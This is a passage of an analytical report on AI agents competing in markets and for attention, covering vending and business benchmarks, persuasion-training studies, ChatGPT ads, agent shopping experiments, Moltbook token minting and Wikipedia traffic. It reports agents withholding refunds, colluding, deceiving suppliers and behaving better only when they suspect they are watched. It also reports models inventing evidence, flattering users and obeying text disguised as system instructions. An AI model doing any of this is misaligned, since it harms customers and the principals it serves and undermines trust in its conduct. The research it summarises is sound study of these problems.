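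*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three of the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, each launched five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. All 15 lost money. The figures below are calculated from the results for each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
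|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either, so we can't infer much from the losses about what these agents could do in a year. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but ranked first because it spent only $65 per business on advertising. An investor would presumably want a business that people buy from, and profit over such a short period is a poor measure of that.

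The rules also required easy refunds and banned unsolicited messages to strangers. Agents in the Arena could treat refunds as an optional expense, but here they were a condition of taking part. An owner who knows what an agent is likely to neglect can set similar rules, at least for things as easy to specify as a refund.

### Simulated customers and blunt instructions

Agents often realise that no real people are involved in the simulations. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Simulations may therefore exaggerate how badly an agent would treat real customers, just as bluffing at poker doesn't mean that someone lies at work. But an agent that knows it is in a simulation may also behave better. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because it suspected that the simulation would penalise it, and Andon Labs found that it seemed to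 act out of fear of the consequences rather than on principle. An agent like that might behave worse in a real market if it expected nobody to check.

TechFeed reports Petersson's argument that nobody has established whether models can tell a benchmark from real business as reliably as people can tell a video game from life. It also notes that Anthropic, in its own tests published five days before the vending results, had found Opus 5 to be the least deceptive of its recent models. Both results may be right, since an agent can be honest in an ordinary conversation and still bluff a wholesaler. Anyone who wants to know how an agent will behave in a particular business should probably test it on that business's work.

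The instructions may also have encouraged misconduct. Some versions told agents to do "whatever it takes" to maximise their balance. A profile of the testing company, *Andon Labs*, quotes a prompt for the model Claude Mythos Preview that threatened to shut down underperforming agents. Agents could email management about problems, but TechRepublic reports that every email got the same automated reply and no action followed. An agent could reasonably conclude that its principal did not care how it made money.

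A human manager with the same instructions would probably still pay refunds, because most people know that "maximise profit" does not mean "keep money you owe". An agent may need to be told this. TechRepublic cites a separate benchmark in which AI managers supervised other AI systems. Clearly instructing the managers not to coerce those systems reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. This is encouraging because an instruction is easy to add, while penalties and certification for market agents need someone to enforce them. It would be useful to rerun the Arena with one extra sentence about honesty and see how far the 12.6% falls.

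### From refunds to budget meetings

Customers, suppliers and rivals lost out in these tests. Some agents dropped honesty and fair dealing when only money counted towards their score, which supports the claim that agents neglect goals they aren't scored on. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model would predict the same of an employee with a strong bonus. But the neglect was far from complete, and it varied more between models than a theory based only on incentives would suggest.

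None of the tests measured a civic or creative goal. An agent's refusal to refund a vending machine customer doesn't show whether it would disrupt a budget debate or discourage people from voting or writing poems. Agents might treat civic goals better than they treat refunds, because a refund reduces the agent's balance, while leaving a meeting notice at the top of a forum would barely reduce a seller's profit. They might also treat them worse, because residents who never saw the notice wouldn't complain about it as a customer owed $2 would.

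A small change to the Arena could test this more directly. Each vending machine could have a screen on which its agent shows either notices from the town or adverts that bring in a little extra money. Researchers could vary how much the adverts earn, how many rivals each agent faces and whether the instructions mention the notices. If the notices disappeared only when the adverts were lucrative, the main problem would be the income lost by showing notices. If they disappeared even when the adverts earned almost nothing, but stayed up once the instructions mentioned them, the main problem would be that nobody had told the agents the notices mattered.

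## What happens when AI systems compete for attention and visibility?

The vending agents' score was a bank balance. When agents compete for attention or visibility, the score depends on what an audience chooses to click, share, vote for or recommend. An agent can raise this score by being useful or interesting, but also by flattering, frightening or misleading people.

### Training a model on whatever wins

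*Moloch's Bargain*, by Batu El and James Zou, tests what happens when an audience's choices are used to train a model. It uses two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, in three settings: selling electronics, running for office and posting about the news.

1. The model received a source text, which was an Amazon product description, a real candidate's biography or a news article. There were 1,024 of each for training.
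2. It reasoned in private and wrote competing messages based on that text.
3. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 people with different biographies. Each of them commented on two messages and picked one.
4. El and Zou trained the model to produce more messages like the majority's favourite. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the 20 comments.
5. The trained model competed against its original self on 1,024 new texts, and GPT-4o checked the messages for falsehoods and other problems.

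The models had instructions to stay truthful, but the training rewarded only winning. After the second version of the training, the models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of choices against the original models, where 50% would mean no improvement. The table shows the share of messages with each problem before and after that training.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
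| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but most rose by only a percentage point or two. The largest figure in the study's abstract, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, and the new version still won 52.4% of choices against the original, so a model can gain readers while producing less disinformation.

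Some of the other figures that the abstract pairs come from different runs, such as Llama's gain in votes and Qwen's rise in election disinformation. Pairing figures from the same run changes their size but not the general direction.

The checks also treated small errors and serious ones alike. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material, which could mislead a buyer. Another wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. That counted as disinformation, though it would give few readers a false picture of the attack.

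El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches, one from the original Llama and one from the trained version. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to the simulated audience's 55.9%. This is good evidence that the simulation predicted which sales pitches people prefer. It does not show that people liked the false pitches in particular, and El and Zou ran no such test for votes or social media posts.

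Other results depended more on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, sex, education, income and where they lived instead of by biography, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric again rose, on average by 18% and 19% from their earlier levels. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

The simulated audience was also unusually easy to fool, because it could not look anything up, return a watch case or remember who had misled it. Real customers and voters can do all three, though voters find out about a false claim much later than customers do, if at all.

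### Invented evidence at the Old Bailey

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment in which inventions are easier to spot. Models played the prosecutor in real trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could treat any factual claim the list didn't support as an invention. Another model played a juror and gave a probability of conviction after each of three speeches. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how far that probability rose.

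In one case from 1804, a man was accused of murdering a neighbour during a ghost scare. The prosecutor told the juror that nobody had reported seeing a ghost that night, a claim that was not in the evidence.

Before training, the models made up about one claim per trial when facing a stubborn juror, who started at a 10% probability of conviction. After 100 rounds of training, they made up more than six. The smaller model also became more persuasive, moving the juror by 86 percentage points instead of 49. The habit of making up claims carried over to tasks the models weren't trained on, such as persuading a buyer to view a house.

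To find out why, Wei and colleagues compared the tactics used in 8,800 trials. The tactics most closely linked to a large change in the juror's belief included misrepresentation, false information and pressure on the juror, but also ordinary logical argument. A reward based only on the juror's belief does not depend on which tactic changed it, so training can settle on whichever is easiest to find.

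Some of the models' inventions were not lies, because as training went on the models became worse at recognising their own false claims, even when asked about them directly. But teaching them to spot inventions almost perfectly left their use of bad tactics about the same, so failure to recognise false claims was not the main problem.

A list of forbidden tactics improved the models' conduct at first, but the effect faded as training for persuasion continued, and some models mentioned a ban in their reasoning and then broke it. An extra sentence about honesty may therefore work better on a vending agent that has finished training than on a model whose training still rewards dishonesty.

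Changing the reward worked better. When Wei and colleagues subtracted points for each forbidden tactic, the models used fewer than half as many, and they still moved jurors about a quarter further than before training. The penalty did take away a lot of their persuasive power, though. In the vending tests the model that earned the most never lied, but honesty seems to be a bigger disadvantage when the whole task is to change somebody's mind.

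### Assistants that learn from approval

A similar problem appeared in ChatGPT in late April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its main model, and the model began to flatter users and agree with bad ideas. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. The company later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. People tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

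OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The trial before launch is perhaps more worrying, because users seemed to like the new version while some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI went with the users. People complained within days because the flattery was so obvious, but they might not notice a model that became slightly more agreeable every few months.

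Unlike thumbs-up ratings, advertising in ChatGPT has earned OpenAI money since February 2026. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), ad sales reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August and help pay for the free version. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports a rate of $3 billion just after Cyber Monday, though the $2 billion rate before the holidays is probably more typical.

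The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* puts ChatGPT's audience at more than 1.2 billion people a week. However, MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that some advertising agencies had complained of seeing no results.

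Osmundson (2026) explains in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model interprets the conversation and an auction helps decide which adverts appear. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) adds that this process runs separately from the one that writes the answers. A plumber can therefore pay to appear near an answer about leaking taps, but the payment should not put his name in the answer.

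This separation protects the answers from individual advertisers, but OpenAI still has an incentive to encourage more conversations, especially about things people buy. Somebody choosing a boiler is worth more to advertisers than somebody trying to understand the school budget. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to prolong chats or steer them towards shopping. But the GPT-4o update shows that a reward can change an assistant in ways its developer did not intend, so it matters whether advertising revenue ever influences how OpenAI trains or chooses its models.

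An AI assistant that actively sells products could be very effective. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 people chose eBooks, some of which the researchers had randomly selected as sponsored. People chose sponsored books far more often when a chatbot actively recommended them than when the books appeared prominently in search results. But chatbot users were not significantly less likely than search users to keep their book when offered $1 instead. They may have been quite happy with their choice, or the $1 offer may be too crude to measure regret.

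### What people click on and what they want

Social media feeds were ranking posts by engagement long before assistants carried adverts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with what its users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten posts in each of 806 users' ordinary feeds and the ten most recent posts from accounts each user followed. The users then rated the posts in random order, without knowing which set each post came from.

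The table gives differences in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly the typical gap between a post and the average.

| Measure | Engagement feed compared with most recent posts |
|---|---|
| Anger in all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger in political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Users wanted to see such posts, all topics | +0.06 |
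| Users wanted to see such posts, politics only | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the engagement feed, so clicks and replies carried some information about what they wanted. But the political posts it showed them were angrier, and users wanted them less. A feed that relied on engagement might therefore work reasonably well for recipes and football while making civic argument worse, and the problem would not show up in its average satisfaction score.

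Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's posts by what the user said they wanted. The re-ranked feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because this removed posts from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by what people say they want is better than ranking by their clicks, but it is not enough to produce a good public debate. When posts tied, ranking the less hostile ones higher reduced hostility without showing users more posts from their own side.

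The study covered a single moment and about 20 posts per user, so it cannot show lasting harm. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram that changed people's feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on political hostility. That experiment could not show what happens when the ranking rewards angrier posts and writers learn to produce them. AI agents could learn to do this far faster than people, since they can try hundreds of versions of a post and keep the one with the most replies.

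### When software does the choosing

In all these cases people still saw the posts or adverts. *Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible internet where people hand over whole tasks to agents, which do the browsing. The agents would find services in directories that list what each service can do and how reliable it has been.

In *Who Are We Recommending To?*, Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026) describe an agent attention economy, in which services and content providers compete to be selected by agents instead of clicked on by people. The researchers work for Spotify, which itself recommends things to people. They expect people to hand over a choice most readily when they can say in advance what they want, software can check the result, and a mistake would matter little. People would therefore hand over reordering printer paper, which meets all three conditions,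 more readily than planning a honeymoon, which meets none.

Their example of a morning briefing on AI policy falls in between, because the agent picks the stories and a person reads them. A digest of a neighbourhood forum would work the same way. A resident would still decide which meetings to attend, but might never hear about the budget meeting if the agent left it out.

Adverts designed for people lose their effect when an AI agent reads the page instead, which also threatens publishers who depend on advertising income. Abdollahpouri and colleagues expect sellers to turn to what agents read, such as product data and service guarantees. Some sellers will improve these honestly, but others may exaggerate them or hide instructions to the agent in the text.

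### Position, wording and speed

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to see what influences an agent's choice. The shop showed eight versions of a product, such as a stapler or toothpaste, in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions and randomly changed prices, ratings and tags, then asked three AI models to buy something suitable for a typical person.

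All three models favoured products in the top row, but they favoured different columns. Claude Sonnet 4 chose an otherwise identical product about five times as often in the middle of the top row as in the bottom right corner. Telling the models to ignore position or replacing the web page with a plain list made little difference. One model favoured the bottom row, but a newer version of it favoured the top, so an update to a model could suddenly change a seller's income.

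Tags and ratings also had strong effects. The table shows how often each model would choose a product that it would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

A tag warning that only a few items were left, which is often used to hurry human shoppers, had no clear effect on two of the models and made the third less likely to choose the product. An endorsement from the shop helped a product far more than either kind of marketing. This gives the shop a lot of power, because it can decide which product to endorse.

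Wording mattered less often, but sometimes a great deal. Allouah and colleagues had another AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing any features. This had no significant effect in three-quarters of cases, but in one of the others, a mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases rose by 21.8 percentage points. A seller may therefore sometimes earn more by improving a product's description than by improving the product.

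Speed mattered most in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a larger simulation by Microsoft with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by agents. A customer's agent searched for, say, a Mexican restaurant with live music, contacted some of those it found, received offers and paid for one. The agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. Replying first was worth 10 to 30 times as much as replying late.

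Suppose one plumber's agent offers to fix a tap for $120 after one second, and another offers $90 after ten. A customer's agent that accepts the first offer pays $30 more to save nine seconds, though the customer would almost certainly have been willing to wait. If agents generally chose this way, plumbers would gain more from faster software than from lower prices or better work.

The order of search results had little effect on the best models in this market, unlike in the mock shop. One likely reason is that these agents talked to businesses before choosing, so their choices were affected by the order of replies rather than the order of the list. Sellers had different things to compete on in each experiment because the markets worked differently.

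Bansal and colleagues also tried to trick the agents with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rival restaurants and text disguised as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two small models were much easier to manipulate, and when they met disguised instructions they often sent all of their payments to the business using them. These models date from 2025, so the exact figures are out of date, but people will probably keep using cheaper and weaker agents alongside the best ones.

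### Is an agent's attention scarce?

A person who has scrolled through 300 adverts is unlikely to read the next post carefully, while an agent can read them all with the same care. If people compete for attention mainly because readers are tired and easily distracted, agents should make much of that effort pointless. The mock shop partly supports this, since false urgency did not help sellers and the models penalised sponsored products. A forum agent could also find the budget notice among hundreds of sales posts, which would undo much of the harm the extra posts cause.

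But agents can run short of attention for other reasons. Most models in Bansal and colleagues' market contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers did worse with most models, and their total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the extra conversations cluttered the agents' working memory and brought in more poor offers early on. Reading also costs money, so even an excellent agent will stop reading at some point, and sellers will compete to reach it before then.

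Developers can reduce some of these weaknesses. A market could hold all offers for a minute and then release them together, which would end the race to reply first. An agent could check a seller's claims against the manufacturer's website. The AI customers in *Moloch's Bargain* had no way to do this, so they could reward an invented silicone case as easily as a real one. El and Zou note that their simulation more closely matches markets where the buyers are also AI models. Whether lying is profitable in such a market will depend a lot on how often buyers check sellers' claims.

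Even if a resident's agent were perfect, posts would compete for a place in its digest, because the resident has only a few minutes to read it. The café can pay for software that rewrites its posts until agents pick them, while a volunteer writing up the budget meeting may not think to do this. But the volunteer's agent could do the same rewriting for a few cents, and a resident's agent has no reason to prefer the café unless somebody pays for the placement.

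An agent that works well could also do civic harm by giving people only what they ask for. In the survey of Front Porch Forum's members, most said they had gone to an event or public meeting because of something they saw on the forum. Some had presumably opened it for another reason, such as to look for a second-hand lamp. If an agent had searched for the lamp instead, they would not have seen the notices about events and meetings. A resident could ask the agent to mention public meetings as well, but would have to care about them already.

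## What happened on a social network built for AI agents?

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within two weeks it had filled with posts whose only purpose was to create digital tokens. It was a public site where thousands of people ran agents for their own reasons, not a mock shop or a simulated audience, so it offers a rough test of whether posts that make money displace conversation.

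Moltbook looked like Reddit. Agents posted in topic forums, commented and voted, while people were only supposed to watch. The site claimed more than 1.5 million agents by 2 February, though most never posted (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026, *Let There Be Claws*). Security researchers traced the 1.5 million to about 17,000 human accounts (Ning Li, 2026, *The Moltbook Illusion*). News coverage focused on agents that seemed to have founded a lobster religion or turned against humanity. Meta bought the site on 10 March (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026, *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*).

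### How a post could earn a token

Ayan collected 2.19 million posts from the site's first 61 days. The transactional posts, 62.8% of the total, were commands for software to read, mostly to create ("mint") tokens. A typical one looked like this:

`{"p":"mbc-20","op":"mint","tick":"CLAW","amt":"100"}`

The first item names the protocol, or set of rules, that the command follows. The others ask for the operation "mint", a token called CLAW and an amount of 100. Tokens reached their owners in four steps:

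1. Somebody posted a command that launched a token and set its maximum supply.
2. An agent published the minting command as an ordinary post.
3. A separate website, which scanned Moltbook for such commands, credited the agent with 100 CLAW.
4. The agent's principal, or "operator" in most studies of Moltbook, linked the agent to a digital wallet and could then claim the tokens on the Base blockchain.

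Moltbook did not pay for any of this. Outside developers adapted the protocol from a way of creating tokens on Bitcoin, and operators set their agents to use it, presumably to speculate. Li mentions a meme token that rose 1,800% during the excitement about the site.

A command could earn tokens even if nobody read it, so a minting agent could use the forum as free storage, whereas an agent competing for engagement at least has to interest somebody.

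### Did minting displace conversation?

On 9 February, the busiest day, 356,484 of the 371,221 posts Ayan collected (96%) were transactional. The other 14,737 were conversational, slightly more than the average of about 13,400 a day over the whole period, so agents were still talking at about their usual rate. Minting then slowed sharply, while conversational posts continued at a fairly steady pace. By March, the two kinds of post were about equally common each day.

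Only 3.7% of the agents that posted produced both conversation and token-minting transactions. Of these, 58% began with transactions, whereas most should have started with conversation if minting had drawn them away from it. Among those active for at least a week, 59% moved towards conversation over time and 19% towards minting. Minting also took few resources from conversation, since a minting command is about 78 characters long and agents don't have limited free time to divide between the two.

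Displacement is more likely to show up in replies, because an agent that checks the site reads only some of the posts. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found in *Form Without Function* that the share of posts with any comment fell from 90.1% in the week before 5 February to 32.0% in the week after. Much of the fall came from a sudden, large increase in transactional posts, only 8.2% of which ever got a comment. But Ayan found that only 61.3% of conversational posts got a comment over the two months, so they may have lost some replies too.

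Minting was not the only possible cause. On 8 February Moltbook limited new agents to 20 comments in their first day, and their average first-day activity fell by 88%. Earlier comment numbers were also artificially high. Li found that four accounts, probably controlled by one person, had written 32% of all comments up to 5 February, nearly all of them on that day.

Agents' votes favoured other posts over financial ones, but by much less than the published averages suggest. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied the first nine days and found that posts related to cryptocurrency scored 34.3 on average, against 96.3 for other posts. But four posts, each scoring more than 585,000, together held about a third of all the points on the site. The highest score in Gautam and colleagues' later data is 8,014, so these four scores were probably errors or vote-rigging that the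 site later corrected. If none of the four posts counted as crypto-related, removing them would cut the average for other posts to about 51, which is still above the crypto average but much closer to it.

Agents also voted too rarely for scores to reveal much about what they liked. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. Moltbook's guidance had encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but the checklist they followed on each visit did not include voting until about 1 March.

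The slowdown in minting is also hard to interpret, because the site kept changing its rules. On 14 February it told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in the main forum, and such posts there fell by 83%. But all posts in that forum fell by about 80% at the same time, so the ban may have done little at first. Crypto's share of the forum dropped to 15.1% by late February. It then jumped to 53.1% after 25 February, when the site let agents follow each other more freely and introduced a maths puzzle for posters, so minting had not simply become less popular.

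One finding does suggest that money matters when taking part requires effort. After a security breach, Moltbook went offline and operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li found that promotional posts then rose from 20.1% to 28.0% of all posts, while casual social posts became about 60% less common. Operators with something to sell seem to have been more willing to reconnect their agents.

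There may also have been little real conversation to displace. Ayan found that comments matched the posts above them better than chance would predict, but 93.4% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads, and their classifier detected disagreement in only 0.01% of the exchanges it examined.

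### Why estimates of financial content differ

Several studies put the share of posts that were financial at around 60%, but they counted different things. Zhang and colleagues searched for keywords, including "MOLT", which is both the name of a token and the first half of the site's own name. It appeared in 44,094 of the 76,359 posts they flagged. Excluding those posts would reduce the share to 23%, which is too low because some of them were about tokens.

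Ayan avoided this problem by matching the exact formats of commands. That method excludes conversations about money, though about 11% of the conversational posts were about cryptocurrency or finance. Gautam and colleagues used broader patterns that also matched mentions of wallets, token names and promotion.

*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), a study of security risks on the site, sorted the most-discussed posts, the 4,943 with more than 50 comments, by topic. Just over 180 were about cryptocurrency and trading.

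| Study | Period in 2026 | What counted as financial | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January to 5 February | Any of a list of keywords | 55.5% |
| Ayan | 27 January to 29 March | Commands in known formats | 62.8% |
| Gautam and colleagues | 27 January to 14 April | Patterns for tokens, wallets and promotion | 64.1% |
| 10a Labs | 28 January to 13 February | Topic, among heavily discussed posts only | About 4% |

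The first three figures are close partly by coincidence, since Zhang and colleagues' data end before minting peaked. The last figure is the best guide to what agents talked about, as opposed to what filled the site. Minting was hardly noticeable in Moltbook's most active threads.

### Who was acting?

Many agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, free software that wakes an agent at set intervals to check the site. Li reasoned that an agent left to its schedule would post at regular intervals, and that a person telling it to post would break the pattern. For each agent with at least three posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Three gaps of four hours each give zero, while gaps of one, one and ten hours give a figure above 1. Li took a result below 0.5 as a sign that the agent was following its schedule, and a result above 1 as a sign that a person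 was prompting it.

By this test, 26.5% of the agents looked autonomous and 36.8% looked human-prompted, with the rest in between. Li then traced six viral themes to the first agent that posted about each. Three, including machine consciousness and the lobster religion, began with irregular agents. One began with an agent in the middle range, and the other two with agents that had posted too little to classify. Li concludes that people were behind most of the viral material.

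That conclusion is plausible, but irregular timing is weak evidence for it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents they tested, and these were plainly automated. One acted 58,995 times, typically about a hundredth of a second apart. Software that works in bursts would fail Li's test just as a person would. Also, the first agent to mention a theme may not be the one that made it popular.

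Regular timing also does not show that an agent chose its own goal. Li classed 64% of one small group of posts about minting CLAW as autonomous, but an operator who set an agent to mint every four hours would produce the same regular timing.

Evidence other than timing also points to human direction. 10a Labs points out that operators write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. People could also use scripts to post through agents' accounts, and one agent's account published 4,999 posts in a minute. Zhang and colleagues found the same CLAW command posted 2,411 times under 136 agent names, which suggests that a few people ran many of the minting agents.

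The number of people involved is harder to determine. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 106,916 accounts on the social network X were linked to agents, and that nearly all of them controlled only one agent. But 71% of those accounts had no profile picture or description, so many of them could be throwaway accounts belonging to the same people.

The minting boom is therefore good evidence about people's incentives. When each post could earn something and cost almost nothing, operators and their software flooded a free public space in under two weeks, without encouragement from its owners. A town forum that let agents post freely would be vulnerable to the same flooding if outsiders found a way to make its posts worth money. The boom gives less support to the pricing claim, because the commands were a new kind of post and did not put a price on conversations that agents used to have for free.

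The agents often followed their instructions closely, so the token boom is not evidence that they wanted tokens. Around 1 March, Moltbook changed its checklist to tell agents not to post just because time had passed. Posts fell from 33,868 a day to 17,616, although the data cover only four days after the change. To learn whether agents would seek tokens without being told to, someone would have to leave tokens out of their instructions and count how many minted them anyway.

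### After Meta bought the site

Meta's purchase had no visible effect on the number of posts. Gautam and colleagues followed the site until 14 April and found a median of about 20,400 posts a day in March and April. Minting continued under the new owner. The two main minting forums held about 412,000 posts by 29 March in Ayan's data and 498,000 by 14 April in Gautam and colleagues' data. Ayan missed about 7% of all posts, which would explain only part of the increase.

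The site then kept going for months. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), revised in October 2026, reports more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. That is only about 10,000 more agents than Ayan had found by the end of March, so most of the later posts probably came from agents that were already there.

Posts seem to be getting fewer replies. Moltbook's own totals at the end of March average about six comments per post, or just over four without the 4.4 million comments made on 5 February. If the October figures are about as complete, posts since the end of March have averaged fewer than three comments.

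## Are creative work and shared knowledge losing ground?

People make encyclopedias, programming forums and free software, often without pay, and many other people and AI agents depend on them. Losing these would matter more than losing the Moltbook conversations that token commands may have drowned out, which few people would miss. The danger is that agents will keep using this work while taking away the rewards that lead people to produce it.

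### What readers give back

People who publish for free usually get something in return. A programmer who answers strangers' questions may gain a reputation and then a job, and a small news site can show adverts beside its articles. Henner (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, lists three ways page views keep Wikipedia going. Visitors see donation banners, readers who notice a mistake sometimes become editors, and editors can see that people read their work.

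Suppose a resident's boiler keeps losing pressure, and a plumber has written a free online guide to the problem. If the resident's agent reads the guide and explains what to do, the guide has helped the resident. But the plumber's site gets no visitor, nobody sees its adverts, and nobody writes in to say that the third step is wrong. Most of the evidence so far concerns chatbots and search summaries, which also read for people but don't carry out whole tasks. Agents that do could reduce visits even further.

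Websites already get few visitors in return for the pages AI companies collect. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from the internet company Cloudflare that in mid-2025 Anthropic's crawler fetched 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent to a site. This ratio doesn't measure how many readers the sites lost, since software that collects pages to train a model wouldn't have sent many visitors anyway.

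A creator who gets fewer visits can lose income, an audience or the ability to keep creating. An essayist whose readers now get her ideas from a chatbot has lost an audience, even if the ideas reach more people than before. If she also sold adverts, she has lost income. But this displaces her creative goal only if she then writes less or writes worse.

Publishers that depend on advertising lose income first. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports a Digital Content Next survey of premium publishers, which found that visits from Google search over eight weeks in mid-2025 were a median 10% lower than a year earlier. Suppose a local news site has 100,000 visits a month, 60,000 of them from Google, and earns $15 in advertising per 1,000 visits. A 10% fall in Google visits would reduce its monthly advertising income of $1,500 by $90, or 6%. If agents replaced half of its Google visits,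 it would lose $450, or 30%, but would still have to pay the same amount to send a reporter to a council meeting.

Bandara and colleagues also cite falls of 70% to 80% in some publishers' search traffic, but those figures are second-hand and come partly from companies that sell search marketing tools. Neither set of figures measures advertising income directly. Some of that income may move to Google, which now sells adverts in its own AI summaries. Wagman (2026) argues in *AI is consuming human knowledge* that such losses weaken the incentive to produce expensive original work, and wants agents to pay for what they read.

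### Wikipedia's missing visitors

Wikipedia does not earn money from adverts. It relies on public donations and mostly volunteer editors (Pew Research Center, 2026). In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, reported that human page views were roughly 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. The Foundation attributed the fall to generative AI and search summaries, according to Pew Research Center.

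The best test of that explanation uses a difference in timing. Google made AI Overviews, which are summaries above the ordinary search results, a standard feature for US users in May 2024, but users in the European Union did not get them by default until 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this gap as follows:

1. They matched about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with the German versions, and about 530,000 with the French versions.
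2. They counted each article's monthly visits from search engines for five months before the US launch and eight months from the launch onwards.
3. They compared the change in English with the change in the other language, which removes seasonal swings and other trends that affect both.

Visits to the English articles fell by 5.5% relative to the German ones and 4.8% relative to the French ones, a drop of about 100 million visits a month. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on people who had the summaries was probably larger. If the whole drop came from American readers, their visits fell by 12% to 14%, though Google was also introducing the summaries in other countries during those months.

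Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reports that Google disputes this way of measuring referrals. The comparison could also reflect any other change from May 2024 that affected English searches but not German or French ones. Still, a loss of around 5% from a single feature is plausible, and large for a site that gets most of its readers through search.

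AI explains the long decline in Wikipedia's traffic less fully. Villa (2026), in *Wikipedia's traffic drop*, sampled 5,000 of the encyclopedia's most important articles and found that views across eight languages had fallen 26% since 2016–2019. Articles on mathematics, physical sciences and technology lost between 43% and 85% of their views, while those on people and geography lost less than 10% in half the languages. This pattern is consistent with students now asking chatbots to explain topics such as logarithms. But English Wikipedia lost the least, about 15%, even though English speakers have had some of the best chatbots.

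Villa thinks AI is probably the biggest factor, but also points to social media, apps and changes to Google search. Henner, a former chair of the Foundation's board, is more sceptical and calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire". He argues that younger people scroll through short pieces of content instead of looking things up.

### Are the editors leaving too?

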